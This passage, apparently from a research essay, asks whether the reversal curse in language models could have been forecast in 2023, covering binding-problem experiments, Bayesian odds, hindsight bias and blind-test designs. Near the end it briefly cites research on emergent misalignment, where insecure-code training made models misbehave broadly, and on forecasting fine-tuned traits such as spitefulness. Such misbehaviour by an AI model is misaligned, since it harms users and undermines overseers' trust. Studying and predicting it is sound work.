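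A careful forecaster could have discounted models' success in conversation even without this study. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had reported in 2022 that transformers generalize differently from information in context than from information in weights. Onoe and colleagues had found in May 2023 that a new definition helped a model much more when it was in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on it. Both results were reasons to treat the two settings separately, though neither concerned reversal.

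### Training text gave both orders

The training data gave a second reason to expect success. A model that has read thousands of facts in both orders might learn that facts can be reversed and apply this to new ones.

However, much of that text gives less practice than it seems to. *The Reversal Curse* points out that both orders often occur in one document, as when a passage calls Valentina Tereshkova the first woman in space and the next sentence begins "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". The name is already in the text, so the model can copy it, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models probably did when every sentence repeated the name. When the two orders occur in separate documents, the model has to produce the name from the description, but it can learn that sentence as a separate fact. In both cases, the model can predict the name without learning a general rule.

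It was not known until later whether a transformer could learn the rule. Wang and Sun (2025) found in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that it could, under unusual conditions. They trained GPT-2-style models on artificial facts with six pairs of inverse relations. The models saw facts about one set of entities in both directions, as examples of the rule. They saw each fact about a separate set in only one direction and had to supply the other. Each entity was a single unit with its own learned vector, so the models never had to read or write a name.

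Wang and Sun scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. A correct answer counts as 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the score is the average. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the number of layers and entities. They somewhat overstate the models' performance, because Wang and Sun reported the best score each model reached on the test questions during training.

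Wang and Sun then gave every entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Standard transformers got 0.0% of the reversals right, whatever their depth, even though the training data still included the examples of both orders.

They conjecture that the reversal curse is a case of the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a brain or network combines scattered information into one concept. One of the two causes they propose is that a transformer represents a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to write the name, and nothing ensures that the two representations match. Grosse's team had suggested something similar in August 2023.

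The other part is entanglement, meaning that learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. Suppose the names of two people produce activations α and β in a layer that turns names into concepts, and the resulting concepts are the vectors a and b. If both people appear in the same training step, the first concept changes by

Δa = −η‖α‖² (∂L/∂a) − η(αᵀβ)(∂L/∂b)

Here η is the learning rate and L is the training error. The first term improves the model's representation of the first person. The second term changes that representation in a direction that fits the other person, and it is zero only if the two names activate separate units. Tom Smith and Tom Jones share a token, so their activations probably overlap.

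To test the conjecture, the team built a model that predicts the concept of the next entity instead of its name. This model reversed facts, but less well when it had more layers or when more people shared each name token. With 20 people per token, deeper models could score almost zero. Adding a memory layer that keeps names apart improved the scores considerably. The same layer did not help standard transformers, so entanglement cannot be the only obstacle.

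These experiments support the conjecture without establishing it. The improved model needed its designers to mark where concepts begin and end, and two-token names are a crude substitute for real ones. The success without names also seems to conflict with Coda-Forno and colleagues' result, in which an autoregressive model stayed near zero despite seeing 99% of its facts in both orders. Wang and Sun trained on more entities, for three million steps, and apparently used the same vector for an entity in questions and answers, and any of these differences might explain the apparent conflict.

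The argument from training text was therefore partly right. Examples in both orders can teach a transformer to reverse other facts, at least in an artificial setting, so there was reason to doubt the robustness claim. But the argument failed for named people, and a forecaster in 2023 could not have known it would.

### Paraphrases and BERT

Another reason for optimism was the finding in *Taken out of context* that paraphrases helped models generalize. It became public only on 1 September, along with the reversal failure, so it could have misled the researchers more easily than an outsider.

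Paraphrases did not help with reversal because they kept the original order. Berglund and colleagues also trained the smallest GPT-3 on 40,000 examples, with 100 paraphrases per fact. Where the description had come first in training, the model named the right person 99.9% of the time, but it got nothing right in reverse. These results come from a single run.

Only one of these reasons, BERT's success with inverse relations, came from a test of reversal. That result did not apply to left-to-right models, because masking had trained BERT to predict each entity from the other. A forecaster could have seen this difference in training in 2020, but not how much it would matter.

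### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence that points in different directions. A forecaster starts with odds for a claim and multiplies them by a factor for each result. The factor is the probability of seeing that result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

new odds = old odds × P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

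A factor above 1 favors the claim, and one below 1 counts against it.

The example below applies this to the no-transfer claim. The numbers are illustrative, and a reasonable person could choose others. The starting odds of 1 to 4 represent someone who thinks training in one direction will probably help in the other, but has read enough about simple networks to allow a 20% chance that it won't.

| Evidence | Date | Factor | Odds afterwards | Probability of no transfer |
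|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Before 2020 | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| BERT reverses artificial facts | 2020 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 13% |
| The ROME edit works one way | 2022 | 2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| RippleEdits | July 2023 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 28% |
| Influence functions | August 2023 | 5 | 1.95 | 66% |

BERT's factor of 0.6 would be right if, for example, BERT had a 48% chance of succeeding given that GPT-3 shows no transfer and an 80% chance given that it does. The effect is modest because BERT's training differs so much from GPT-3's.

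The factor of 2 for the ROME edit is based mostly on the signs that GPT models look up facts under the subject's name, and on the edited model's continued ability to name the tower in Paris. The failed swap alone justifies a factor close to 1, because ROME's formula makes a one-way edit almost certain whether or not ordinary training transfers to the reverse direction. The factor for RippleEdits is only 1.3 because few of its questions, if any, were reversals.

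The influence-function result gets the largest factor because it came closest to testing the claim directly, and did so in large pretrained autoregressive models. It is still far from proof because it relied on approximations and estimated only the effect of small changes. If these limitations reduced its factor from 5 to 2, the final probability would be 44%.

Other choices matter about as much:

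| Change to the example | Final probability |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Influence functions count for 2 instead of 5 | 44% |
| BERT counts for nothing, because of masking | 76% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 9 | 46% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 1 | 89% |

The final probability therefore depends heavily on the forecaster's judgment, and the timing of the change less so. Most of the change came in August 2023, six weeks before the cutoff, unless the forecaster gave the evidence from influence functions little weight. In the main example, the results from 2020 to July 2023 together raised the probability by only eight points.

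### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the results are independent given that the claim is true, and also given that it is false. Several of them are not. The ROME edit and the influence functions both depend on how feed-forward layers store a fact, with the change to the weights tied to what the model had read by that point. Someone who had already learned this from ROME's Eiffel Tower edit would have found part of the August influence-function result less informative.

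If the influence functions provided the same evidence as the ROME edit, the edit's factor of 2 should be removed, which lowers the odds to 0.975 and the probability from 66% to 49%. RippleEdits overlaps too, since many of its scores came from facts edited with ROME. Removing its factor as well lowers the probability to 43%. If the other numbers are right, the probability is between 43% and 66%, depending on how much the results overlap.

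Marcus's 1998 argument describes much the same mechanism in a simpler network, so including it as another factor would add to the double counting. The starting odds can also overlap with later factors. A forecaster who started at 20% because BERT had reversed facts, and then multiplied the odds by 0.6 for BERT, would be using the same evidence twice.

### Judging the evidence after the result

Everyone who now assigns these factors knows what happened to GPT-3. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how such knowledge affects judgment, in a paper later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some also read which outcome had occurred, though this information was false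 for most groups.

Students who did not know the outcome of the war gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won thought the chance had been 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, reading that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds rose by a factor of 1.96 on average, and tended to rise more for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

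Asking people to ignore what they knew barely reduced its effect on their estimates. In a second experiment, students were asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and their estimates still shifted by an average of 9.2 points. The average shift was 8.7 points when others were asked to guess the estimates of students who did not know the outcome.

The outcome students had read about also affected which facts they considered relevant. On a seven-point scale, students who were given no outcome rated the relevance of British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses at 4.28. The rating was 5.78 among students who had read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurka victory. Knowing about the reversal curse could easily have a similar effect on how we read the short paragraph in which Meng and colleagues called ROME's edits directional. In 2022 that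 paragraph described one limitation of one editing method, though it now looks like a clear warning.

Later replications of these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff studied a related bias in judgments about the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that a replication of that work with 608 people succeeded but found a somewhat smaller effect.

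Fischhoff's factor of 1.96 gives a sense of scale, but it cannot be used to correct the judgments of researchers reading technical papers, because it comes from students reading short passages. Dividing the final odds in the example by 1.96 would lower the probability from 66% to about 50%. Overstating each of the four factors by only 19% would be enough to double the final odds.

Some of the change in judgment after a result is justified. GPT-3's failure is evidence for the key-value account of stored facts, so that account deserves more weight now. But a forecaster in 2022 did not have that evidence and should not get credit for it.

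People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Ruth Beyth and Fischhoff asked people how likely various events were. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Statements from September 2023 that the reversal curse was unsurprising are therefore weak evidence about what anyone would have predicted. Marcus's passage about Cain and Abel is much better evidence because he published it in 1998.

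### Choosing cases after the result

Knowing the outcome also affects which studies people look for. Anyone searching for signs of the reversal curse will find the studies of one-way edits, influence functions and macaques, because their results resemble the curse.

If GPT-3 had reversed the celebrity facts, a similar search could have produced an equally convincing history of that result. It would have begun with Kahana's students and Hinton's family network, and used BERT's 98% as its main evidence. It would have left out ROME's one-way edits or treated them as an oddity of the method.

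A simple example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose there are ten relevant results, of which five double the odds for a claim and five halve them. Together they leave the odds unchanged. Someone who recalls four of the supporting results and only one of the opposing ones will multiply the odds by

2⁴ × ½ = 8

The four factors in the reversal calculation multiply to 7.8. The evidence has some value, since any fair collection would include the work on influence functions. But selective choice of evidence can by itself give a product that large, and including BERT does not prove that the rest of the sample is fair.

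### A fairer test

The best time to ask for forecasts was before the result came out. The reversal curse team did ask a number of AI researchers, many of whom were surprised, but it did not publish whom it asked or what they had read. Owain Evans, a member of the team, later took part in a more deliberate attempt, a small survey about a different finding, that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in general. He described the survey in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Respondents had to predict the result without being told that it was surprising, and they did not expect it.

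A similar test of the reversal curse would still be possible with people who understand machine learning but have not heard of the result. One group could read only work published by the end of 2022, another could also read RippleEdits, and a third could read the influence-function paper as well. A control group would read nothing. All four groups would give probabilities for the three claims and guess GPT-3's accuracy in reverse.

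The organizers would need to choose the papers as carefully as the participants. Someone who does not know the outcome should collect the papers, using a neutral question such as how language models generalize from facts in their training data. The organizers should also mix the questions about reversal with others about experiments in which generalization succeeded. Otherwise participants could guess that the organizers had a failure in mind.

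Current language models would make poor participants because their training data includes accounts of the reversal curse. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes the general problem that a model trained on accounts written after an event may only repeat the outcome when asked for a forecast. One remedy is to use models whose training data stops early enough. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, present chat models that were each trained only on text from before a fixed date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, which cover the period from the first tests of BERT to the reversal curse.

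Researchers could give the papers from 2023 to a model whose training data stops at the end of 2022, ask it to forecast the reversal curse, and put the same question to a later model from the same family. The difference between the two forecasts would roughly measure hindsight. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses such a comparison on financial news to separate what a model could have predicted at the time from what it gained by seeing later text. But some models trained only on text up to a set date are weak, as *DatedGPT* notes of ChronoGPT, and a model that cannot follow the papers would be a poor substitute for a careful human forecaster.

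No one appears to have tested whether forecasters who didn't know about the reversal curse could have predicted it. Work on related questions suggests that predicting such results is hard even now. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) list the reversal curse among findings that have surprised researchers in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained models to show one trait, such as spitefulness or cooperation, and measured the effect on others. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which did not see the results, had a correlation with them of at most about 0.35. Results from the same fine-tuning experiment on other models were much better predictors, with a correlation of 0.71.

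Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked AI systems whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would make a model misbehave in a particular way. They scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where this happened than to one where it did not, so random guessing would score 50%. The systems that answered directly scored between 48% and 65%. A more structured method reached 80%. In that method, an AI rated how strongly the dataset encouraged the misbehavior, and this rating was combined with the target model's existing tendencies and the frequency of the behavior in earlier experiments. Forecasters in 2023 had no comparable record of how often models fail to draw simple inferences from new facts.

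Records of past experiments also help predict results in other areas of AI research. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 experiments and found that models predicted new results better when given information from earlier experiments in the same setting. A similar test of human forecasters could use the design of *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), which pooled the judgments of five experts on each question. Together, the five spent more than 45 minutes per question.

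A blind test would also need many questions to show whether its forecasters were well calibrated. If someone had put the no-transfer claim at 66% in August 2023, we could not judge from GPT-3's failure whether 66% was the right number. We would need to see whether about two-thirds of a long series of similar forecasts were correct.
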